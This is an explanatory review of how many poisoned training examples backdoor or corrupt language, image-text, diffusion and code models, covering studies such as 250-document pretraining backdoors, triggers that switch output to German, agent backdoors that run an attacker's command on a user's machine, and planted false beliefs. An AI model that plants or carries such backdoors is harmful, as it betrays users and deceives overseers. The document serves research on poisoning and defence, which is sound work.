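# How many poisoned examples it takes: image-text, diffusion and code models compared with language models

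## What counts as a poison dose

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants examples in a machine-learning model's training set so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Research has since moved to models trained on data from the open web, where anyone can publish. These include chatbots, image generators, systems that match pictures to captions and programs that complete code. Their training sets are growing and are already too large for people to check.

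A poison dose can be measured as a percentage of the training data or as a number of examples. Earlier studies of language models mostly gave the attacker a fixed percentage, which assumes that a training set a hundred times larger needs a hundred times as many poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number instead and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried. Image and code models may behave differently, because some of them are trained differently and because attackers have different goals for them.

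### Counts, rates and elasticity

The poison count, N, is the number of poisoned examples in the training set. The poison rate, N/D, is that count divided by D, the size of the whole set. An example is a document for a language model, a captioned image for an image model and usually a source file for a code model. Some studies instead count tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The rate in tokens differs from the rate in documents when the poisoned documents are longer or shorter than the rest.

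Training often passes over the same data several times, so the number of exposures is the poison count multiplied by the number of passes. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained image-text models for 30 passes, so 300 poisoned pairs made 9,000 exposures. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an open chat model, they made a single pass, so exposures equaled the poison count. Two studies that report the same count can therefore differ greatly in how often the model trained on the poison.

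A poison dose also has to be stated with the effect it produces. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, but researchers choose very different test cases. For an attack that switches a model's output from English to German, Souly and colleagues counted the responses that switched. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models to test an attack on one particular photograph and counted the models that gave it the false label. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, poisoned image generators and counted the pictures that a separate classifier assigned to the wrong subject. Unpoisoned models already score up to 8% on that measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) doesn't measure attack success. It relates the poison rate to perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary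 writing. General damage of that kind could well depend on the poison rate while a hidden behaviour depends on the number of poisoned examples, and the two findings would not contradict each other.

With a fixed target for success, say 90%, the counts needed at two dataset sizes yield a single figure for how the dose scales. The size elasticity is

ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(D₂/D₁)

where N₁ and N₂ are the counts needed in sets of size D₁ and D₂. It is roughly the percentage by which the needed count rises when the set grows by one percent. Suppose 250 poisons suffice in a set of one million examples and the set grows to 100 million. At an elasticity of 0 the attacker still needs 250. At 0.5 the need rises by the square root of 100, to 2,500. At 1 it rises to 25,000, and the poison rate stays where it was, at 0.025%. An elasticity at or near 0 is the constant-count pattern.

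Experiments give only rough estimates of this elasticity because they test only a few poison counts. If 100 poisons fail and 250 succeed in both sets in the example, each true threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and the elasticity could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2. If the set had grown only tenfold, the same results would allow a range of about −0.4 to 0.4.

One theoretical argument points towards an elasticity of 1. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a case right, the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate is at most on the order of D/n, where D is the size of the dataset. This limit grows in proportion to D. However, it applies to the best possible defence, and ordinary training, which has no built-in defence, may fail with far fewer poisoned examples. According to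 *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), the conjecture has been rigorously proved only for two special cases.

### How the four kinds of model learn

A language model learns by predicting the next token at every position in a text. It assigns a probability to each possible token, and the loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. A document therefore gives the model about as many predictions to learn from as it has tokens. In the largest experiments by Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish, so each document counted as one poisoned example but trained the model on hundreds of predictions about what follows the trigger.

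Contrastive image-text models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, consist of two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and the other does the same for a caption. Write sᵢⱼ for the similarity between image i and caption j. Training handles the pairs in batches, and the loss for image i, leaving out a scaling constant, is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The loss falls as the image moves closer to its own caption and further from the others. Those other captions, which belong to different images, are the batch negatives. Carlini and Terzis used batches of 1,024 pairs, which gave each image 1,023 of them. A poisoned pair, an image with a false caption, enters the same calculation. Its loss can fall because the image's vector moves, which is what the attacker wants, or because the caption's vector moves, which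 may leave the image where it was. For that reason Carlini and Terzis regard contrastive models as harder to poison, in this one respect, than classifiers that learn from fixed labels.

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds random noise ε of a known strength to an image and has the network predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. In its simplest form, the loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖², where ε̂ is the prediction. Most current systems do this on a compressed version of the image to save computation. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt at every step. Training on a picture of a cat captioned "a dog in the snow" makes the network more likely to produce cats when the caption mentions a dog, and each correctly captioned picture of a dog counteracts this. The loss has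 no batch negatives, meaning it doesn't compare the caption with other captions, so the association between a word and its picture depends on the images whose captions contain the word.

Code-completion models train with the same next-token loss as language models, but on source files instead of prose, and many of them begin as general language models. Some also learn to fill a gap using the code before and after it. Code differs from prose in that programmers write the same imports, function calls and configuration lines over and over. An attacker who wants a bad suggestion after a common line therefore competes with every clean file that continues the line properly. If the attacker instead picks a phrase that no ordinary programmer writes, no clean files compete with the poisoned ones.

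The stage of training also matters, partly because it changes what D means. Training from scratch starts with random weights and uses the full dataset. Continued training takes a finished model and trains it further on newly collected data, often with much the same objective. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a narrower task or style, usually with far less data; Shan and colleagues mention home users who fine-tune an image generator on 10 to 20 pictures by one artist. In their continued-training experiments, they updated models with 100,000 new captioned images, and two of those models had already been trained on about 600 million. For those two, a thousand poisons would be about 1% of the new data but less than 0.0002% of their total training data. A poison rate for continued training is therefore close to meaningless unless its denominator is given.

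### What the attacker wants changed

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small patch in the corner of an image. Targeted poisoning uses no trigger and aims to change the model's output for one chosen input, such as a particular photograph that the attacker wants labelled "basketball". Prompt-specific poisoning also uses no trigger, but it affects many more inputs because it changes what an image generator draws for an ordinary word. Shan and colleagues describe a model that draws cats for any prompt containing "dog".

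These goals differ greatly in how much competing clean data the poison must overcome. Competing clean data are the clean examples that teach the model the opposite of what the poison teaches for the same trigger or concept, and C is their number. In prompt-specific poisoning against the concept "dog", every properly captioned dog counts toward C. Shan and colleagues say the poison must offset the clean images of the concept and of related concepts. They consider this feasible because of concept sparsity, which means that any one concept makes up a very small share of a large image dataset. For a backdoor with a rare trigger, C is practically zero. A dog with a patch in the corner still looks like a dog, and the clean data teach the model about dogs, but no clean example pairs the patch with an answer other than the attacker's. Targeted poisoning falls in between, because the chosen photograph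 is normally absent from the training set but similar photographs with honest captions may be plentiful.

This difference affects the elasticity. Suppose dogs make up 0.1% of an image collection and new images come from the same sources as the old. A set of one million then has 1,000 dogs, and a set of 100 million has 100,000. If the poison must reach some fixed fraction of C, the needed count also rises a hundredfold, and the elasticity is 1. If nobody else uses the trigger, C stays at zero however large the set becomes, and this reasoning gives no grounds to expect the needed count to rise. NIST reports a similar relation for attacks on classifiers that target a whole subpopulation of inputs, where the number of poisons is proportional to the subpopulation's size. So a difference between a backdoored language model and an image generator with a corrupted word might come from the kind of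 model, the goal of the attack, or both.

### What an experiment has to vary

To test for a constant count, an experimenter has to hold the poison count fixed and vary the amount of clean data. If N varies while D stays fixed, N/D rises in proportion to N, so the success curve has the same shape plotted against either one. Carlini and Terzis ran both kinds of experiment. In some, they planted between 150 and 1,500 poisoned pairs in a single set of three million, which shows that more poison works better but not how the required count scales with dataset size. In others, they kept the count at 300 or 75 while the dataset ranged from 50,000 to three million pairs, and only these runs provide evidence about the elasticity of their backdoor.

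*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) compares language models of several sizes at token poison rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. This comparison shows how strongly a given rate affects each model, but it cannot show whether a smaller, constant number of poisoned examples would have been enough, because at a fixed rate that number grows with the training set.

If clean data are added while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the model must either train for more steps or make fewer passes over the data, and with fewer passes it sees the poison less often. Developers also tend to give larger models more data, which makes the effects of model size and data size hard to separate. Souly and colleagues addressed this problem by training their two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text for their size.

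The kind of clean data can matter more than the amount, and adding more does not always help the defender. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model told to answer only in German. Each prompt contained the name "Michael", and none of the lists contained any German. Training on these lists alone had no noticeable effect. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction and from prompts without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when ordinary questions mentioned Michael. The extra training steps do not explain this result, because training on the poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German. Adding clean data made the same poison stronger, so the elasticity over this range is in effect negative.

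Their explanation is that, in the poison alone, the trigger and the task always occur together, and the model attributes the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger break the tie. They express this in a simple regression model, where the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + k/N + k/(a + qM))

Here N is the number of poisoned examples, M is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and k represent the training's resistance to change, and a is much smaller than k. As M grows, the last term vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + k/N), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and k = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 without clean data and 0.77 with unlimited clean data of the same kind.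 They offer the model as a simplified hypothesis about contrast, so unrelated clean data (q = 0) have no effect in it.

They found a similar effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They poisoned its training data with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. On digits the poison did not include, the patch produced a 7 in 9.8% of cases. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised that to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%. On the digits the poison did include, the patch worked almost every time with or without clean data, so the clean data changed only how far the backdoor spread to other digits.

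It is unclear how much of this carries over to pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues did not test. In their number-list experiments, the benefit of adding clean data reversed once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. A few hundred poisoned documents in a corpus of billions of tokens are far sparser than that.

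## Language-model pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as the dataset grows comes from language models trained from scratch on datasets of very different sizes. Such runs are expensive, and few groups have attempted them. In 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities described their experiments as the largest on pretraining poisoning up to then.

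### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed computing budget. That came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, which brought the total to eight combinations of model size and data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each combination at random positions and repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

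Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then the gibberish. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 openings of unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output. Gibberish has a very high perplexity because each token in it is improbable. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since text at that level is noticeably degraded.

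The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

This rules out a constant rate over the range tested. The smallest dataset held 6 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion, a 43-fold difference. Since 100 documents were too few for the smallest dataset, the largest would have required more than 4,300 if the number needed grew in proportion to the data, but 250 were enough. Even if the number grew with the square root of dataset size, an elasticity of 0.5, the largest would have required more than 650. The threshold is between 100 and 250 documents for both datasets, so the elasticity is between about −0.24 and 0.24.

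The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, which is more detailed evidence than whether it worked at the end. At any given fraction of training, each model had processed about the same number of poisoned documents, but the 13-billion-parameter model had processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one. The results were most similar with 500 poisoned documents, where the ranges across seeds overlapped for all the models.

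Most of these comparisons change model size and the amount of data together. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, so their quicker learning could offset the dilution by clean text. The runs on half and double the usual data avoid this problem because they keep model size fixed, but they cover only a fourfold range. If each run is scored only as a success or failure, the results rule out the possibility that a model of fixed size needs a constant proportion of poisoned documents. The number needed could still grow with the amount of data, with an elasticity of up to about 0.66.

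### Percentages and counts

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The average is well above the 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish in each document, probably because the researchers drew the gibberish from one tokenizer's vocabulary and counted it with another, which would split random strings into more tokens. The figure of 250 covers only documents that are in the training set. Planted web pages first have to get through crawling and data preparation, the steps that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* traces, so an attacker would probably have to publish more than 250.

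In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had defined the dose as a percentage of the training tokens and given the attacker 0.1%. In the 13-billion-parameter model's dataset, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Souly and colleagues needed only about one six-hundredth as many.

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, all on the same 100 billion tokens. They then put the models through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Here these were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. They tried four attacks:

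- a trigger that produces gibberish
- a trigger that makes the model repeat its prompt, which could reveal private text
- a trigger that makes it comply with harmful requests
- a false belief or product preference, planted without any trigger

When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, every attack except the one meant to make the model comply with harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts.

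They lowered the poisoning rate only for the gibberish attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the attack was still clearly effective at 0.001%, but they do not claim the same for 0.0001%. Since every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, 1 million poisoned tokens were enough and 100,000 probably were not. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 168,000 poisoned tokens (100 documents) and succeeded with 420,000, both within that range. The two studies used different documents and tested their models at different stages, so the match is only rough, but the older study's percentages do not conflict with a constant count. Because it used only one dataset size, it could not show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

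Its design separates model size from data size, which most of the 72 runs could not do. The lowest clearly effective rate was the same for all five models, but the tested rates were ten times apart, so a severalfold difference between small and large models could have gone unnoticed. Larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that repeats the prompt, so model size may matter more for some behaviours than for others.

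General damage to a model does seem to follow the rate. In the training runs behind *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, compared with an unpoisoned twin, fits

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poison rate and, in this formula only, C is a fitted constant. If the poison count stays fixed while the dataset grows, ε = N/D falls and the damage shrinks in proportion to D⁻ᵃ. This holds only roughly, because a and C also change with model size and training time. The theory starts from the observation that a should normally be 2. A small amount of poison shifts the model's weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near its minimum the clean loss rises with the square of that distance. The fitted exponents are not whole numbers, which the theory explains by data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information.

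The runs used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do. Still, if both patterns held, 250 documents would harm ordinary text less as the dataset grew, while the trigger kept working. Tests of general quality would then be a poor way to detect the poison.

### A change of language in Pythia

Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, to vary the clean data without changing the model. Pythia's developers published many intermediate versions along with the training state, so Souly and colleagues could resume training the 6.9-billion-parameter model after 71,000 of its 143,000 batches. A batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and training updates the weights once per batch.

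A second attack aimed to make the model switch from English to German instead of producing gibberish. In each poisoned sequence, the trigger appeared at a random position and a German translation replaced the next 300 tokens of English. This attack is a fairer test of whether the pattern extends to useful behaviours, because the model has to keep writing coherently in another language rather than just break down.

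The researchers trained for 300 steps with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The success rates followed nearly the same curve when plotted against the number of poisoned sequences seen so far. After the same number of poisoned sequences, a run at 0.1% had read about 50 times as much data since the poisoning began as a run at 5%. These two rates can be compared only over the start of the curve, because 300 steps include about 300 poisoned sequences at 0.1% and more than 15,000 at 5%.

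Another test varied how much clean text the model was trained on before any poison. The researchers took versions of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on entirely poisoned batches, with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) held constant. All three reached a high success rate after four batches. About four batches were also enough when each version kept its original learning rate, though the earliest version's results were noisier. Accordingly, the equation the researchers fitted to their Pythia data has no term for dataset size.

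Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, far more than the 250 documents that were enough in the runs from scratch. Part of the reason may be how densely the poison was packed. When the researchers filled 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch with poison, the attack needed more poisoned sequences at higher densities to reach the same level of success. They tentatively suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Putting a hundred poisoned sequences in one batch gives the model only one such update, instead of the hundred it would get if each were in a separate batch.

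This idea would also help to explain the constant count. In a large pretraining run, nearly every poisoned document is the only one in its batch, so adding clean batches leaves the number of poisoned updates at N. A fine-tuning result from Clarke and colleagues partly fits this explanation. When batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example, attack success declined with 500 poisoned examples but not with 1,500, where it stayed between 42% and 62% even at an average of 0.48 per batch. The number of poisoned updates cannot be the whole explanation, because success should then have held steady with 500 examples too.

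### Forgetting and post-training

More clean data also gives the model more time to forget one poisoned document before the next appears. In the 13-billion-parameter model's dataset, 250 poisoned documents are on average about a billion tokens apart, compared with 48 million for the 600-million-parameter model. The number of documents needed can stay constant only if the model retains what it learned from one until the next.

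The Pythia runs suggest that training on clean data removes a backdoor slowly. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps (about 3.6 billion tokens). Its success rate declined gradually, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. They tested only three mixtures and drew no rule. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

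In another run, the model received five poisoned batches just before the end of training and then finished the normal schedule on clean data. The attack's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so most of the drop came early. The backdoor also became more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when it saw a phrase that merely resembled the trigger, but clean training soon corrected most of those errors.

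Gaps of a billion tokens are therefore short compared with the time this backdoor took to fade, which may partly explain why the constant count holds. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 40 billion tokens apart, and neither set of experiments tested forgetting over that distance. Real training runs also use far more text per parameter. According to Zhang and colleagues, their 100 billion tokens are about 5% of the full training run of OLMo, the open model whose design they copied. The full run for the 7-billion-parameter version uses nearly 300 tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues used at most 40.

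There is some evidence that pretraining backdoors still work in models larger than 13 billion parameters. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French language models pretrained with two language-switching triggers, each planted with 25,600 poisoned samples. The triggers worked in more than 89% of tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and more than 98% on the 8-billion and 24-billion models. But 25,600 is about a hundred times the 250 documents discussed here, and the paper reports no lower doses, so the number needed at 24 billion parameters remains unknown. Souly and colleagues trained only dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

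Ordinary clean text is a mild test of persistence because it does not address the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues also tested what they call simulated alignment, in which they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. German output was a stand-in for harmful output. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been through general instruction training. The gibberish models, which support the main claim about 250 documents, had no post-training.

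In other studies, backdoor persistence varied with the behaviour and the training stage. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived both stages of post-training at doses of about 1 million tokens or more. Their backdoor for harmful requests did not survive even at 100 million tokens, and post-training includes safety examples that directly oppose this behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data gave a success rate above 90%, but a later stage of clean DPO deactivated the backdoor in a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

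### A backdoor that has to act

Agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands, provide a harder test of whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. They poisoned only the pretraining data, planting a backdoor that makes the finished agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The models then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The researchers counted a test prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts, a looser measure than the share of single responses.

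The two triggers were a rare string and an ordinary type of file path. With 0.1% of 100 billion tokens poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of prompts containing the file path and 10.5% of prompts containing the rare string. Post-training barely weakened the file-path backdoor, which still worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 91.3% after DPO. Models trained without poison never produced the command. So a backdoor from pretraining can survive a full and fairly realistic post-training process, at least at this dose.

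However, the dose was about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses, training each model on a dataset matched to its size. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the finished agent produced the command.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model, 15B tokens | 1.7B model, 40B tokens | 4B model, 100B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | rare string 0; file path 0 | rare string 0; file path 0 | file path 0 |
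| 2,500 | rare string 0.1; file path 0 | file path 0 | rare string 1.4 |
| 50,000 | rare string 0.6 | rare string 20.8 | rare string 0.8 |

Using 250 poisoned documents, which was enough to produce gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, had no effect here at any model size, partly because these documents were shorter. They averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held only 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the dose that worked for Souly and colleagues. But 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than that dose, and the agent still produced the command on at most 1.4% of prompts. Producing the command is harder to learn than producing gibberish, and the behaviour also had to survive post-training. Hu and colleagues could not easily separate these two causes, because a model before post-training has not been trained on the chat format used in the test and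 seldom produces the command, even when the agent it becomes does.

The table does not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed for this behaviour stays constant. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate went from 0.6% to 20.8% and then back to 0.8% as the models and datasets grew. Each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the 4-billion model at the full dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% for the same trigger. A proper test would need a count that works reliably in at least two dataset sizes, and no count did so in these runs.

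The full-dose runs give clear evidence that model size matters. All three models read the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, and average success with the file path rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Individual runs of the middle model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so the averages are imprecise, but the increase is too large to be chance alone. Here a larger model needed less poison for the same effect. If adding clean data makes poison less effective, the two effects could roughly cancel out when developers enlarge models and datasets together, as they normally do. The number of poisoned documents needed would then stay about constant, but it might not for a model of fixed size trained on ever more text.

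### What clean text contradicts

The triggers for gibberish and German output were artificial phrases with no competing clean data, so the near-constant count comes from a case that favours the attacker.

False facts are different because ordinary text often contradicts them. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained existing language models on between 500 and 40,000 synthetic documents that asserted a false claim. The models typically began to treat the claim as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, with more outlandish claims needing more. When the number of training steps was held constant, using far fewer distinct documents and repeating each more often worked about as well for plausible claims, but worse for outlandish ones. An implausible claim presumably conflicts with more of what the model has already learned, which would explain why it needs more documents. These numbers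 cannot be compared directly with 250 documents in pretraining, because the study further trained finished models.

The false-belief attack by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing how the number of poisoned documents needed changes when the text that contradicts them grows with the dataset. They planted conversations in the pretraining data that favoured one product over another or asserted factual errors, such as that California is larger than Texas. The attack used no trigger, and clean text about the same subjects could contradict the poison. The models still leaned towards the planted answers after post-training. However, they tried this attack only at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and only with 100 billion tokens, so they did not measure how the number needed changes with dataset size.

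## Image-text models trained from scratch on poisoned captions

Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor in CLIP stayed about as strong when they held the number of poisoned images fixed and increased the dataset sixtyfold. This is the closest early parallel to the finding by Souly and colleagues, four years later, that 250 documents could poison a language model of any size they tried. But given the numbers of poisoned images Carlini and Terzis chose, the number needed could still grow with the dataset more than their flat result suggests.

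### Three images in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch, with a ResNet-50 for the images and a Transformer for the captions. They used two datasets of captioned web images, Conceptual Captions (3 million pairs) and a subset of YFCC (15 million pairs). Training each model took about 100 GPU-hours on the smaller dataset and 600 on the larger.

A trained CLIP model can classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a basketball", and picks the one whose vector lies closest to the image's. The alternative is to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on CLIP's image vectors. The researchers did this with 50,000 labelled pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

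For targeted poisoning, they picked a photograph and a false label at random and added copies of the photograph with captions that mentioned the label. The captions had to vary so that training would move the photograph's vector rather than the caption's. If every copy had the same caption, moving that caption's vector would lower the loss just as well. With many different captions, the text encoder would have to move all their vectors, so training should tend to move the photograph's vector instead, which lowers the loss on every poisoned pair at once.

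Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million made the model give the photograph its false label 40% of the time in zero-shot classification. Carlini and Terzis contrast this poisoning rate, 0.0001%, with the 0.1% that an earlier attack on semi-supervised learning required. Part of this thousandfold difference may come from the size of the dataset.

The backdoor took a hundred times as many poisoned images as the targeted attack to reach a roughly similar success rate, with the same dataset and training. Its trigger was a small checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the image. Each poisoned pair put the patch on a different picture, because the attack had to work on any picture. The researchers tried 150, 300 and 1,500 poisoned pairs, training 32 models with each number. (The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 0.0005%, apparently a misprint for 0.005%.) With 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the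 data, the patch produced the attacker's label about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification.

Targeted poisoning fooled either both the zero-shot classifier and the linear probe or neither. The backdoor patch could fool the zero-shot classifier without fooling the linear probe, and the researchers did not explain why.

### A score for the backdoor

The three backdoor doses alone took about 10,000 GPU-hours. To test more conditions, Carlini and Terzis switched to a measure that varies less from one model to the next, so that 8 models per condition were enough. They call it the backdoor z-score and define it as

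z = ( mean⟨f(u⊕b), f(v⊕b)⟩ − mean⟨f(u), f(v)⟩ ) / Var⟨f(u), f(v)⟩

Here f is the image encoder, u and v are images from a dataset, u⊕b is image u with the patch added, and the angle brackets denote the similarity of two vectors. The score measures how much more similar the encoder's outputs for two unrelated images become when both images have the patch.

The printed z-score formula divides by the variance, but the reported numbers fit the usual definition, which divides by the standard deviation. In one poisoned model, clean images had an average similarity of about 0.1 and patched images 0.78, a difference the researchers describe as five standard deviations. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 and a variance of about 0.02. Dividing by the variance would therefore give a score near 37, whereas the researchers report scores between 5 and 6 for successful backdoors.

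The z-score is an indirect measure of success. It measures whether patched images cluster together, but not whether they cluster near the attacker's label. Carlini and Terzis justify it by showing that the probability of the model giving two images the same label rises exponentially with the similarity of its representations of them. All the results on dataset size, model size and patch placement rely on this score.

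### Sixty times as much clean data

Training on more than 3 million pairs for every condition would have cost too much, so the researchers fixed the number of poisoned images at 300 or 75 and shrank the dataset to as few as 50,000 pairs. With 300 poisoned images, the score was almost the same at every dataset size. With 75, it stayed steady up to a million pairs but fell at 2 and 3 million, the only statistically significant change in the experiment.

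The table gives the poison rate and the average number of poisoned images in a batch of 1,024.

| Pairs in the dataset | 300 poisoned images | 75 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.6%; 6.1 per batch; works | 0.15%; 1.5 per batch; works |
| 1 million | 0.03%; 0.31 per batch; works | 0.0075%; 0.08 per batch; works |
| 2 million | 0.015%; 0.15 per batch; works | 0.0038%; 0.04 per batch; weaker |
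| 3 million | 0.01%; 0.10 per batch; works | 0.0025%; 0.03 per batch; weaker |

With 300 poisoned images, the average number of poisoned images falls from six per batch to one in every ten batches, and the backdoor is no weaker. Evidently, a poisoned image works without others in the same batch.

Spreading the poison out may even help the attacker. The model sees the 300 poisoned images a total of 9,000 times at every dataset size. Training on the smallest dataset takes about 1,500 updates, nearly all of which include poison. Training on the largest takes 88,000, of which roughly 8,600 include poison. If the number of poisoned updates matters, as Souly and colleagues tentatively suggest for language models, the larger dataset gives the attacker more of them. The contrastive loss could add a second effect. When six poisoned pairs share a batch, each poisoned image has the other five poisoned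 captions among its negatives, so training pushes it away from captions that describe the label the attacker wants. A poisoned image alone in its batch is pushed away only from clean captions. This experiment tests neither effect directly.

The flat result for 300 images doesn't prove that the required count is constant, because a constant rate could also produce it. If the attacker needed a rate of 0.005%, the required count would be 3 images in the smallest dataset, 50 in a million pairs, 100 in 2 million and 150 in 3 million. A dose of 300 would work everywhere, while 75 would work up to a million pairs and then weaken, which is what happened. A strictly constant count fits slightly worse, because 75 images were enough in one dataset and not in another. The results allow any elasticity from just above 0 to 1 or more.

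The design lacks a dose that failed in the smallest dataset, as 100 documents did for Souly and colleagues. A run with 10 poisoned images in 50,000 pairs, a rate of 0.02%, would have helped. It should succeed if the poisoning rate determines success, and fail if the attacker needs nearly 75 images whatever the size of the dataset. The 300-image runs would also have to extend to larger datasets. If the 75-image backdoor weakened because its rate fell too low, the 300-image backdoor should start to weaken somewhere between 4 and 8 million pairs.

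### Patch position and model size

The 75-image threshold applies to a patch that is always in the same corner. With 75 such images in 3 million pairs, the z-score was 2.5 when the test images also had the patch in that corner. When the patch was at random positions in the poisoned images, 75 of them gave a z-score of almost zero. Beyond about 300 images, however, random placement produced a much stronger backdoor than corner placement, and it worked wherever the patch appeared in the test image. Adding more corner-patch images past that point had little effect.

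A patch in a fixed position is presumably easier to learn from a few examples, while one that moves around needs more examples but the model learns something more general from it. The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs therefore depends on the trigger, even when the model, the data and the target label stay the same. Patch size also mattered. With 75 poisoned images, a 2 by 2 pixel patch did not work, a 4 by 4 patch did, and the score kept rising up to 16 by 16.

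Larger models were easier to poison. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. One with 5 million sometimes did, with scores ranging from 0.3 to 5.4, and at 30 million parameters every score was between 5.1 and 5.9. Hu and colleagues found the same tendency in command-running agents at a much larger scale. Carlini and Terzis kept the model fixed when they varied the dataset, so their tests separate the effect of model size from that of the dataset, unlike most of the language-model runs.

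### The weaker result on YFCC

Another comparison between dataset sizes, this time for the targeted attack, suggests the opposite. Carlini and Terzis remark that poisoning a model trained on YFCC "isn't much harder" than poisoning one trained on Conceptual Captions, although YFCC is five times as large. In their example, 15 poisoned images in 15 million succeed 20% of the time.

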